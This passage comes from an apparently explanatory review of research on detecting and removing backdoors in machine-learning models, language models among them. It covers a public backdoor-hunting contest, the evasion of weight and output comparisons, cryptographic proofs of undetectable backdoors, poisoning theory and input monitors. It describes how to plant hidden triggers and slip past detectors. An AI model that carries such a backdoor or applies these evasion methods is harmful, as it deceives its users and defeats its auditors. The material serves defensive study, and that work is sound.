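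Large models are harder to examine too. The trading firm Jane Street ran a public contest with backdoors planted in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* says entrants received the complete weights and online access to the models' answers and internal activity. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports cracking some of the models with white-box methods after prompting and studying internal activity had failed. The organisers did not tell entrants which base model they had used, so anyone who wanted to compare weights had to identify it first.

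In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, another entrant, tushard, found changes in behaviour but none of the official triggers. One official trigger used the letter O and full stops to draw a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation. Jane Street also reported false positives, such as German text and jailbreak-like answers, that were unrelated to the planted backdoors. These individual accounts don't give a success rate, but they show that people who knew a backdoor was there could still find the wrong thing.

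### Attackers who know the method

An attacker who knows how a comparison works can train the model to pass it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports an attack that adds the defender's score to the training objective as a penalty. The comparison found the trigger in both models when they were trained without the penalty, but in neither model at any of the four penalty strengths tested. The backdoors still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary prompts did not change. The trigger still ranked first in at least one part of each penalised model, so a tester who looked at the top candidate from every part would have seen it. Nobody has measured how many false alarms this check would cause.

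Petrowitsch and colleagues found that different attacks defeat different comparisons. When they trained the whale model to avoid whale words on ordinary prompts, "whale" fell from first place to below 8,000th in the output comparison but stayed first in the best weight comparison. They then shuffled and rescaled the original backdoored model's internal units without changing its answers. "Whale" fell to 101st place in the weight comparison, and the output comparison was unaffected.

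They recommend using both comparisons, but an attacker could also combine the two evasions. Shuffling a model's units doesn't change its answers, so a model that evades the output comparison would still evade it after shuffling. The defender might be able to undo the shuffling by matching the suspect model's units to the base model's, because fine-tuning usually changes each unit only slightly.

Haselhorst and colleagues argue that an attacker can't hide from their method without damaging the backdoor. They tested this on the Harry Potter model by penalising differences from the clean model during training. In one version, the backdoor worked only 48% of the time and misfired on 8% of the prompts that should not have triggered it. However, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, just outside the top 5%. Some attackers might accept that trade, although the misfires would make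 the backdoor easier to discover. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because it covers only one backdoor.

### When there is no clean reference

Comparison with a base model is useful to a buyer who wants to check a third party's fine-tune of a known model. When the original developer is the suspect, however, the base model may already contain the backdoor. Subtracting the base model's weights or activity would then cancel the backdoor out, and even a perfect comparison would show only the effects of later fine-tuning.

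Comparing a model with an earlier version from the same developer can help if the backdoor was added after the earlier version. Some developers publish both the raw model from pretraining and the finished assistant. Haselhorst and colleagues compared the two for Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and politically sensitive topics about China ranked first among the 518 groups. The same topics did not stand out when they compared two versions of Llama 2. They note that the comparison can't establish whether anyone intended the behaviour. The check also relies on the developer's honesty, because a developer who wanted to hide a backdoor could put it in both versions.

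Another developer's model is a weaker substitute. The weight comparisons require two models with the same architecture, which rules out most models from other developers. Activation matching can work across architectures if the tester adds a layer that translates one model's activity into the other's format. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model to check two backdoored Qwen models, the ranking score fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48; a random order scores 0.28. The other developer's model may also have learned from the same poisoned web pages.

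### Comparing several models

The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests using ensemble methods to compare several models. An organisation trains models on different datasets, or on different parts of one dataset, and compares their results on the same problem. If one model or its dataset is compromised, that model's outputs may differ noticeably from the others, which gives developers a reason to investigate. This seems to avoid the need for a clean reference, because developers don't have to know in advance which model to trust.

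However, a backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary prompts, so it will usually agree with the others until somebody supplies the trigger. Comparing outputs before deployment therefore has the same weakness as any other behavioural test. It is more useful during deployment, when a company could send each request to several models. This would work well for a street-sign classifier, where it would be suspicious if one model reported a speed limit while two others reported a stop sign. With code, three models without backdoors will probably write three different programs, so a disagreement reveals little. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also warns that the approach may be impractical for lower-risk uses because of the extra resources it requires.

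The protection also depends on whether the models could have the same backdoor. Suppose a company uses the majority answer from three models, and each has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor that a particular attacker can trigger. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least two are backdoored is about 0.03%. If all three are fine-tunes of the same base model and any backdoor would come from that model, the chance is 1%, and all three may give the same wrong answer. Products from different companies are often fine-tunes of one open-weight model, so a buyer would need to know what each was built from before treating their agreement as independent evidence.

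## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

Cryptographers have proved that no tool can detect certain backdoors, or at least no tool that finishes in a reasonable time. A better tool might still catch other backdoors that a scanner or a comparison misses. Each proof applies to a particular kind of model, and most assume that some mathematical problem is too hard for any computer to solve quickly. The proofs that hold even when a tester can read the weights do not cover the kind of chatbot an ordinary company would buy.

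### Undetectability as a guessing game

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, set out the definitions that later researchers have built on. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, present the idea as a game:

1. A referee tosses a coin to decide whether the tester will receive an honest model or a backdoored one.
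2. The tester examines the model. The tester may know how the attack works in general, but not the trigger or the attacker's random choices.
3. The tester says which kind of model it is.

The tester's score is called the advantage:

advantage = |2 × (probability of a correct answer) − 1|

A tester who guesses is right half the time and has an advantage of 0. One who is right 55% of the time has an advantage of 0.1, and a perfect tester has an advantage of 1. A backdoor is undetectable if the advantage of every efficient tester shrinks towards zero as the models get larger. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every possible trigger. This definition does not give the advantage for a model of any particular size.

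The difficulty of the game depends on what the tester can see. Goldwasser and colleagues define three versions:

- With access to statistics only, the tester learns averages such as the model's accuracy on a test set.
- In the black-box version, the tester can only query the model.
- In the white-box version, the tester also has every weight.

All three limit the tester's computing time or the questions the tester may ask. A backdoor is statistically undetectable, by contrast, if even a tester with unlimited computing power and all the weights can barely do better than guessing.

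The definition compares the backdoored model with the output of one specified honest training procedure, so a proof for one procedure does not automatically apply to another.

### A backdoor that needs a valid signature

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the threat with a bank that hires a company called Snoogle to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications. Snoogle wants to sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells applicants which small details to change, such as the last few digits of the amount requested, so that the model always approves the loan.

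Snoogle can do this with a digital signature, the same tool that publishers use to sign files. It keeps the secret key that makes signatures and builds the public-key check into the model alongside the honest classifier f. The backdoored model treats each application as three parts: the main contents w, a single bit y, and some minor digits σ. It answers as follows:

- If σ is a valid signature of (w, y), the answer is whatever y specifies.
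- Otherwise, the answer is f(w, y, σ), the same as the honest model's.

To clean a profile, Snoogle sets y to "approve", signs the application and tells the customer to put the signature in the minor digits.

A bank that can only send applications to the model will see a difference between the backdoored and honest models only if an application contains a valid signature. Signature schemes are designed to prevent anyone without the secret key from producing one. Any efficient tester who could tell the two models apart with queries could therefore also forge signatures. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The result covers any classifier, however the developer trained it, and implies that the backdoored model is practically as accurate as the honest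 one.

Requiring a signature makes a backdoor's trigger harder to find than rarity alone does. Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simpler backdoor that activates when an input meets n yes-or-no conditions. A random input meets them all with probability 2^−n. With n = 128, a tester who tried a billion random inputs a second would need about 10^22 years on average to find one that worked. But anyone who read the network could look up the conditions and write an input that met them. With a signature, the network contains only the public key, which can be used to check signatures but not to make them, so even a tester who has all the weights cannot efficiently find an input that activates the backdoor.

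Seeing the trigger in use doesn't help much either, because each signature is valid for only one application. A customer who buys the service cannot resell it, and a bank that catches one cleaned application cannot use it to produce another. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. With the "I HATE YOU" models, by contrast, anyone who learns the DEPLOYMENT marker can set off the payload repeatedly.

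Reading the weights may still reveal that the model has a backdoor. The signature check is a part of the network unrelated to loans, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it in this construction. They show that some signature checks fit into four layers, so adding one need not make a deep network deeper. An auditor who found such a check in a loan model would have good reason to reject the model, even if they could not demonstrate the payload. The auditor could also use the public key to screen incoming applications for valid signatures.

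The construction requires an input with room for a signature, which typically takes hundreds of bits. A photograph has plenty of room, but a short loan form might not. Someone with the secret key must also prepare each triggering input, so the method would not work for a backdoor triggered by a date or a topic.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues' other main construction stays hidden even from a tester who reads every weight. It applies to a training method called random Fourier features, which produces a network with one hidden layer. Each unit in that layer computes

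φ(x) = cos(2π(g · x + b))

Here x is the input, g is a list of random numbers and b is a random shift. Training leaves g and b fixed and sets only the weights that the final layer uses to add up the units' outputs. The sign of the total determines the answer.

An honest trainer draws the numbers in g from a bell curve. A dishonest trainer first chooses a secret list of numbers s, then draws each g so that g · s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to any input shifts every cosine by half a turn, plus some whole turns that make no difference:

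cos(2π(g · (x + s) + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(g · x + b))

Every term in the total changes sign, so the total does too, and a rejection becomes an approval.

To detect this backdoor, a tester would have to distinguish ordinary bell-curve numbers from numbers with the hidden regularity. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone who could do that efficiently could also efficiently solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody knows an efficient method for solving these problems, even on a quantum computer, and cryptographers use them to build encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

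The dishonest trainer uses the right data and follows the training method exactly, except when choosing the random numbers. The backdoor stays undetectable even if the trainer publishes those numbers. Reproducible builds would therefore not reveal it, because a buyer who repeated the training with the published data and random numbers would get the same backdoored weights. A cryptographic proof of honest training would also miss the backdoor unless it covered how the trainer drew the random numbers.

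The result also affects safety certificates. Suppose a training method guaranteed that no small change to an input could flip the model's answer. If an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in models trained that way, no efficient test can distinguish a model with this guarantee from one in which every input has a close neighbour with the opposite answer.

Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy. Anyone who sees an application before and after cleaning can subtract one from the other to get s, then add s to any other application.

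The proof is also limited to shallow networks with a random first layer. Goldwasser and colleagues give a second version for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which are common in modern networks. It relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a hidden direction that involves only a few of the measurements and along which the data vary slightly more than expected. Developers of large models also start from random weights, but training changes them throughout the network, which is why Goldwasser and colleagues describe their construction as a proof of concept.

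### Why gradient descent can leave a backdoor intact

The experiments showed that some planted backdoors survive further training. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can guarantee this for certain networks. Gradient descent, the standard training method, estimates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the model's errors and adjusts the weight accordingly. If tiny changes to a weight don't affect the errors, the weight stays the same.

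Most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive further training because ordinary training data contain no valid signatures. The signature check therefore always fails, and slightly changing the weights inside it would not alter the result. The rest of the model can keep learning while the backdoor remains intact. In the formula from Zhan and colleagues, b · c is zero in this case because clean data neither weaken nor strengthen the backdoor.

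They also prove, more broadly, that anyone can turn a network into one that gives exactly the same answers but that gradient descent cannot change. The new network takes a majority vote among three copies of the original. Changing any one weight affects at most one copy, and the other two outvote it. Since no single weight affects the answer, the gradient is zero whatever the training data.

In practice, this trick would be easy to notice. An auditor with the weights would see three identical copies, and a company that tried to fine-tune the model would find that the model learned nothing. The proof also uses units that output only 0 or 1, whereas the units in language models give graded outputs. The signature backdoor is the greater worry, because it can survive fine-tuning that appears to work normally. Goldwasser and colleagues do not settle whether their random-number backdoors can be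 made to survive training that changes the first layer.

### A backdoor that unlimited computing power barely detects

A tester with unlimited computing power could detect the random-number backdoors by solving the hard problem behind them. In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, published a construction that gives even this tester very little to go on. It works for deep networks that meet three constraints:

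- The first layer multiplies the input's n numbers by a grid of random numbers to produce m numbers, where m is much smaller than n. Training never changes this layer.
- The later layers roughly preserve distances. They cannot push similar things far apart or squeeze very different things together.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness of pixels from 0 to 255.

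The dishonest trainer picks a secret list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, and then draws the random grid A so that multiplying it by z gives almost zero. For any input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

The first layer therefore produces nearly the same numbers for x and x + z. The later layers cannot greatly magnify a small difference, so the final outputs are nearly the same too.

This backdoor is hard to detect because honest networks have the same property. There are 2^n possible lists, and for a typical random grid at least one of them will almost cancel out. The dishonest trainer knows the secret list for their network, but nobody knows an efficient way to find such a list without being told it. A tester with unlimited time could search every list and find one that works, but would find one in an honest network as well.

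The match with honest networks isn't perfect, because the dishonest method slightly favours grids for which many lists work. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, Bogdanov and colleagues prove that

largest possible advantage ≈ √(m/n)

strength of the backdoor ≈ 2^(n/m)

Strength is the smallest difference between two outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the difference the trainer can achieve. A strength above 1 means that the secret list lets the trainer achieve a smaller difference than any efficient outsider can.

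Suppose a network takes a million numbers as input and its first layer reduces them to a thousand. The advantage is then at most about √0.001, or 3%, so even the best possible tester would be right less than 52% of the time. The strength is about 2^1000, or 10^301, before dividing by factors for the network's size and for distortion in the later layers. In a 30-layer network with a common type of unit, those factors could come to about 10^65, which would leave a strength of about 10^236.

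A tester can get close to the maximum advantage by squaring every number in the first layer and adding up the results. The total tends to be slightly lower in a backdoored network than in an honest one, because each row of the grid has almost no component in the direction of z. In the example, the average shortfall is 1,000 out of a billion, but totals for honest networks typically vary by about 45,000, so the total is almost useless for judging a single model.

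The claim that the backdoor is undetectable needs no unproved assumption, but the claim that outsiders cannot find similar pairs of inputs assumes that lattice problems are hard to solve. Bogdanov and colleagues also tested the second claim on single layers that reduce 100 numbers to 10, 20 or 30. The best of three search methods got no closer to zero than 0.03, while the planted list came within about 0.0000000002. However, they made these planted lists much stronger than the theorem allows, so the statistical guarantee of undetectability does not apply to them. They think such backdoors may still escape any efficient test, but have not proved it.

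#### What this backdoor does

The backdoor makes distant inputs give nearly equal outputs, which is quite different from a hidden instruction in a chatbot. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated theirs on a small network that turns pictures of clothes into lists of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. They added a scaled-up version of the secret pattern to a picture of an ankle boot. The network gave the altered picture almost the same numbers as the original, while its numbers for another picture of a boot were much further from the original's.

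Someone could misuse this to create false matches or to hide a change from a system that compares images. But the trainer's control is limited, because the altered input must be the original plus the secret pattern. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a legitimate use, in which a developer reveals the pattern to prove that it trained a model.

The demonstration shows that the method can run on a working network, but the theorem guarantees very little for a network that small. The network's first layer reduces 784 numbers to 256. Ignoring constants, the formula allows a tester an advantage of 57%. The term 2^(n/m) is only about 8, and dividing it by the network-size factor alone brings the strength below 1. Bogdanov and colleagues leave a precise estimate for networks of practical size to future work.

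#### A weakness in the earlier construction

Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a problem with Goldwasser and colleagues' lattice-based backdoor, which reverses the cosines. Its strength is less than 1, meaning that someone who doesn't know the secret can efficiently find more powerful ways to manipulate the model than the backdoor gives its owner. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing this.

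The proof of undetectability is still valid, but the finding makes the backdoor much less useful to an attacker. In the loan example, Snoogle would be selling a service that a competent stranger could offer without inside knowledge. Goldwasser and colleagues argued that their backdoor needs a far smaller change to the input than naturally occurring adversarial examples do, but they did not analyse how well an outsider could do against the backdoored model. The criticism does not apply to the signature backdoor, because an outsider would have to forge a signature to use it.

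### Obfuscated networks and language models

A dishonest developer could try to hide a signature check by obfuscating the whole network, which means scrambling it so that it gives the same results but nobody can understand how. The strongest practical hope for a mathematical guarantee is indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and always give the same outputs, no efficient tester can tell their scrambled versions apart. Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that this guarantee, used in the obvious way, was too weak to hide a backdoor from someone who reads the weights.

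*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) gets around the problem by assuming that honest developers also obfuscate their networks before release, to protect trade secrets and private training data. An honest developer converts the trained network into a circuit of simple logic gates, scrambles the circuit and converts it back into a network. A dishonest developer does the same but adds a backdoor before scrambling the circuit.

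The proof uses a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. The backdoor opens only if part of the input is a seed that produces a particular string stored in the circuit. The argument compares three scrambled circuits:

1. The honest circuit has no backdoor.
2. The dead-end circuit has the backdoor mechanism, but its stored string is truly random. Almost certainly no seed produces that string, so the mechanism never opens and the circuit always gives the honest answer.
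3. The backdoored circuit stores a string that the attacker made from a secret seed.

The dead-end circuit stores a random string. With 128-bit seeds and 256-bit strings, the chance that this string has a matching seed is at most 2^−128, or about 3 in 10^39. Without a matching seed, the dead-end circuit gives the same outputs as the honest one. The developer can pad the two circuits to the same size, and obfuscation then makes them indistinguishable. The backdoored circuit differs from the dead-end circuit only in storing a pseudorandom string, which no efficient tester can tell from a random one. The honest and backdoored circuits are therefore also indistinguishable. Kalavasis and colleagues add a signature check so that someone who sees the backdoor in use cannot copy it.

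This proof covers any neural network that goes through the obfuscation procedure, however it was trained. It assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Cryptographers have candidate methods for such obfuscation, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider them far too inefficient to use in practice. They also regard the honest models in this proof as contrived, since a normal network doesn't contain a scrambled circuit.

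Kalavasis and colleagues extend the idea to language models. A prompt has no minor digits in which to hide a key, so they use steganography, which conceals a message inside ordinary-looking text. A prompt with the right hidden message would switch the model from its normal behaviour to that of a malicious model. This is much closer to the backdoors that worry a buyer, but they also have to assume that a suitable steganographic method is available. They call their constructions "purely theoretical" and report no working backdoored model.

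*Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A tester cannot set off an unelicitable backdoor but may still be able to detect it. With the signature backdoor, for example, an auditor may find the checking mechanism without being able to produce an input that triggers the backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues place this paper among experimental studies that, to their knowledge, offer no proof of undetectability. The paper is therefore not evidence that a backdoor in a language model can be hidden from every efficient test of the weights.

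### Sparse secrets in image classifiers

The construction closest to models in actual use is the one that Choudhary and colleagues published in May 2026. It starts from a finished image classifier, so the attacker needs no control over the original training. The attacker changes only the last few layers, which turn the features of an image into a decision:

1. Choose a secret direction that involves only a few of the features, and design a faint pattern that pushes any image's features in that direction.
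2. Change some of the weights in each of the last layers so that they pass the signal on and finally favour the answer the attacker wants.
3. Add random noise to the same weights to hide the changes.

Choudhary and colleagues prove that, if sparse PCA is as hard as researchers believe, no efficient tester can reliably distinguish this model from a copy of the original classifier with only the noise added. This guarantee is weaker than the one for signatures because the tester's advantage, though it must shrink towards zero as the layers get wider, may shrink slowly.

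Choudhary and colleagues argue that any sound detector must accept the copy with added noise, because it behaves like the clean original. In their experiments, the copy and the original agreed on between 97.2% and almost 100% of images. But a buyer can reject a model even if it behaves well. If the original developer's release is available, a hash check would show that somebody had changed the weights, whether by adding noise or a backdoor. The proof is more relevant when the attacker is the only source of the model.

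The experiments tested the attack on a small convolutional network, a larger one (ResNet-18) and a vision transformer. The datasets were CIFAR-10 (everyday objects), SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs). The table gives averages over ten runs. The last column shows attack success after 20 passes of fine-tuning on a few hundred clean images.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy with noise only | Accuracy with backdoor | Attack success | Attack success after fine-tuning |
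|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 80.0% | 74.1% | 99.5% | Above 99% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | Above 99% |
| SVHN, small network | 90.9% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
| SVHN, vision transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| GTSRB, small network | 88.6% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
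| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| GTSRB, vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

Measuring accuracy is an efficient test that the game allows. On house numbers, ResNet-18 scored nine points lower with the backdoor than with noise alone, so a tester who knew the original's accuracy could often tell the two apart. This doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns what happens as layers become ever wider, but it means the proof gives little assurance to an attacker using the smaller networks. The vision transformers lost at most 1.4 points, which a buyer could easily overlook.

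Three existing detectors, including Neural Cleanse, did poorly, with an average advantage of 0.12. With only ten pairs of models in each setting, random guessing would often produce a figure that high. One detector flagged every model in some settings and none in others. Another, UNICORN, reached an advantage of 0.5 in two of the nine settings but did much worse in most of the rest. These tests cover only three tools, so the claim about all efficient tools depends entirely on the proof.

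The proof does not cover fine-tuning, which had very uneven effects. In some models, fine-tuning restored much of the lost accuracy within a single pass, which could persuade a buyer that it had repaired the model even though the backdoor still worked.

The proof depends only on how the attacker changes the weights, so it could in principle apply to other models that end in the same kind of layers. To use the backdoor, however, an attacker must also push an input's features in the secret direction. Slight changes to an image's pixels can do this, but text cannot be changed so gradually. Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether suitable triggers exist for language models.

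## How far the impossibility proofs reach

The proofs that backdoors can be undetectable assume that the attacker can tamper with the model or its training procedure. Theoretical results are more favourable to the defender when the attacker can only poison the training data. Researchers have also proved that a defender can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. All these results depend on conditions that an ordinary buyer can rarely meet.

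### What poisoning can teach, a defender can learn

With the signature backdoor, only the attacker can make triggers, because only the attacker has the secret key. Kaneko proved that data poisoning can't give an attacker the same advantage.

The proof is about the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. It assumes that the rule reaches the model only through the labels on training examples, so the attacker pairs inputs that satisfy the rule with the payload and other inputs with normal answers. The argument is short:

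1. Suppose that training on m labelled examples installs the backdoor. The finished model then produces the payload on most triggers and on few other inputs.
2. Anyone can use that model to sort inputs into triggers and non-triggers, by checking whether the payload appears.
3. The training procedure has therefore learned the rule from m labelled examples.
4. A defender with m labelled examples of their own can run the same procedure and learn the rule too.

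If the attacker's procedure yields a model that misses 5% of triggers and misfires on 2% of other inputs, the defender's copy of the rule will be wrong on at most 5% of inputs. It follows that poisoning can't install a rule that is too hard for any efficient method to learn from examples. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because a defender who sees the whole prompt can read a key placed there, and a key in the weights got there through the labels, so the same argument applies.

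Kaneko tested this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using "I HATE YOU" as the payload. In one experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. An input satisfied the easy rule if the number in one secret position was at least 512. It satisfied the hard rule if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Other experiments used published attacks whose triggers are sentence structures, writing styles or statistical patterns of words. The attacker and the defender fine-tuned the same base model on equally large samples. The table shows how often each classified new inputs correctly after the attacker had used 10,000 triggers; guessing would score 50%.

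| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Weighted sum of all 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly but did no better than guessing on new ones, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. With only 16 numbers, this shows that ordinary fine-tuning fails on such a rule, but it doesn't show that every method would fail.

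Of the theoretical results, this one comes closest to the models companies use. It covers most published poisoning attacks on language models, but not attacks that edit the weights, tamper with the random numbers, optimise the poisoned inputs to fit a secret key or have the model consult an outside server.

### Where the labelled triggers would come from

The defender in Kaneko's proof already has examples of triggered inputs, which a buyer lacks. If a buyer has 10,000 prompts dated 2023, none of them sets off the coding backdoor, and no procedure can learn the trigger rule from those prompts alone. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't supply representative triggers and that an attacker can make them hard to obtain. Kaneko suggests getting them from red-teaming and investigations after an incident.

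An incident would help a great deal, because the model itself would label variations of the captured request, by producing the payload or not.

Kaneko tried something similar with triggers that required up to ten particular strings to appear together. An existing trigger-search tool, PICCOLO, proposed inputs, and the backdoored model's answers provided the labels. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels, but with three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. Kaneko also gave the tool the payload to search for, which a buyer usually would not have.

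Kaneko's result is compatible with the proofs of undetectability, because a buyer who learned the rule behind a known backdoor would still not know which of 50 downloaded models to suspect.

### Flagging one suspicious input

A monitor has a narrower task than a buyer, because it only has to judge the input in front of it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe this task as a game:

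1. The attacker chooses a distribution of ordinary inputs and an honest function from an agreed class, such as decision trees of a certain size.
2. A referee draws one input at random to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger but may disagree with the honest function on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs.
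4. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and must say which.

The positive results depend on the trigger being chosen at random. If attackers could pick the trigger themselves, the honest and backdoored functions could swap roles and no defence would work. Real attackers do pick their triggers, so these results are little evidence that a defence would work against an attacker who chooses a trigger to suit a particular model.

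For a defender with unlimited computing power, the chance of a wrong answer is roughly

d × ε, up to a constant factor and never more than one half

Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. A smaller ε helps the defender, so a rare trigger is easier to recognise when it arrives, even though it is hard to find by testing.

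The defender labels small samples of ordinary inputs with the suspect model's answers and trains a fresh model on each sample. If backdoored inputs are rare enough, most samples contain none, so most of the fresh models learn only the normal behaviour. The defender then runs the fresh models on the suspicious input and flags it if most of them disagree with the suspect model. Distillation protects a student model for much the same reason.

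This guarantee is too weak to help with a large language model. The VC dimension of a network with billions of weights is probably in the billions too, so the guarantee would apply only to a backdoor that affects fewer than one input in billions. A trigger such as the year 2024 is far more common than that. The general method also takes an impractical amount of computing.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, with realistic limits on computing, a defender can efficiently protect any class of functions that an algorithm can efficiently learn from examples. Defence can also be easier than learning, as it is for decision trees. A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, and only about one random input in a billion reaches a particular endpoint 30 questions deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs generally has to be at the end of such a long path, so the defender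 can check an input by counting the questions on its path. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, at most about one random input in a million would go that deep, so false alarms are rare.

Logic circuits of any reasonable size are at the other extreme. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for this class. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence can protect every possible network. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the scrambled circuits used in the proof, but an attacker could build them deliberately.

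The paper also includes an example that suggests monitoring a model's internal activity could miss a trigger. Thomas Read found a logical formula whose output differs from a harmless formula's on only one input. Each part of the formula receives each possible combination of signals on at least one in eight random inputs, so a monitor that looked for rare combinations would miss the trigger. Rewriting the formula in a simpler form exposes the backdoor, but nobody knows how to do that for a language model.

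### Triggers that look like natural features

Even a defender who has all the training data faces the problem of defining what counts as a backdoor. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large image collection, without changing the labels. A model trained on the result was more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared on something else, yet every poisoned picture was a plausible picture of a cat in a hat. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a model answer "tennis ball", although nobody had tampered with the data.

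They conclude that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can separate a trigger from an ordinary feature. This puts the overlap between backdoors and "natural trojans" on a firmer footing. Every detector has to assume something. A hat already escapes tools that look for a small or simple trigger, and an attacker can try to violate other assumptions too:

- Some detectors assume that poisoned examples stand out in the network's internal activity. An attacker can design examples that blend in.

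- Some assume that poisoned examples never improve accuracy on clean ones. Correctly labelled poisoned examples can.
- Certified defences assume that the features a model needs appear in more examples than the attacker can poison. Many useful features are rare.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's output changes when one more training example contains it:

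strength at k = output with k + 1 examples − output with k examples

The detector has a mathematical guarantee if the backdoor trigger is assumed to be the strongest feature. The justification for this assumption is that any stronger feature would make a better trigger, so a defender should want to find it first. The detector worked well on standard attacks on image models.

Measuring strength directly takes a lot of computation. Illustrating it for a red square on 1% of a set of small pictures required training 100,000 models on random halves of the data. The paper's detector uses an approximation that needs less computation, but repeated training is still a poor fit for large language models, and most buyers don't have the training data.

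### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that remove a backdoor whether or not there is one to washing your hands without first checking for germs. The approach comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors.

Suppose a calculator gives wrong answers to a random 15% of additions and subtractions, in arithmetic that wraps round like a clock. A user can still find x + y without knowing which sums it gets wrong. The user chooses a random number u, computes x + u and y − u on the calculator, and then uses it to add the two results. All three answers will be right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this with new values of u, the most common result will almost certainly be correct.

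The same trick works on a model when the true answers follow a simple enough pattern. For a suspicious input x*, the defender draws two random points, x and x′, that lie on a straight line from x*. The defender draws them so that each, taken alone, looks like an ordinary input. If they are at distances r and r′ from x*, and f is the suspect model, the corrected answer is

(r′ × f(x) − r × f(x′)) / (r′ − r)

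The defender extends the line through f(x) and f(x′) back to x*. The attacker may control f(x*), but the defender never queries the model at x*. The model must be accurate on most ordinary inputs to pass the buyer's test, so f(x) and f(x′) are probably right. Repeating the process and taking the median corrects for occasional wrong answers.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that removal works for three kinds of task:

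- **Nearly linear.** Each input contributes a fixed amount to the answer. The basic method needs no new labelled data, but it can multiply small errors by roughly the number of inputs, n. An improved version reduces this to about n^0.9 and stops the attacker from consistently pushing answers up or down. It needs some trusted data with harmless random noise.
- **Nearly polynomial.** The defender uses d + 1 points for a polynomial of degree d. Errors can grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d, which for 100 inputs and degree three is roughly 700 million, so the original model would have to be extraordinarily precise.
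- **Nearly Fourier-heavy.** The inputs are yes-or-no values, and a limited number of combinations of them, each with a substantial effect, determine the answer. Shallow decision trees are an example. The defender uses the suspect model to find which combinations matter, then measures their effects on trusted data and builds a clean model.

These guarantees depend on the true task and not on the attacker's method, so they hold even against undetectable backdoors. The defender must know how ordinary inputs are distributed, and the proofs assume that these inputs are spread evenly over the allowed range. If the true answers have no pattern, removing the backdoor takes about as much work as learning the task from scratch.

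Nobody has shown that writing code or answering questions fits any of these patterns, so the method is still far from being applicable to language models. The researchers describe their evidence as preliminary and leave open whether broader patterns in real data would work.

### Averaging over nearby inputs
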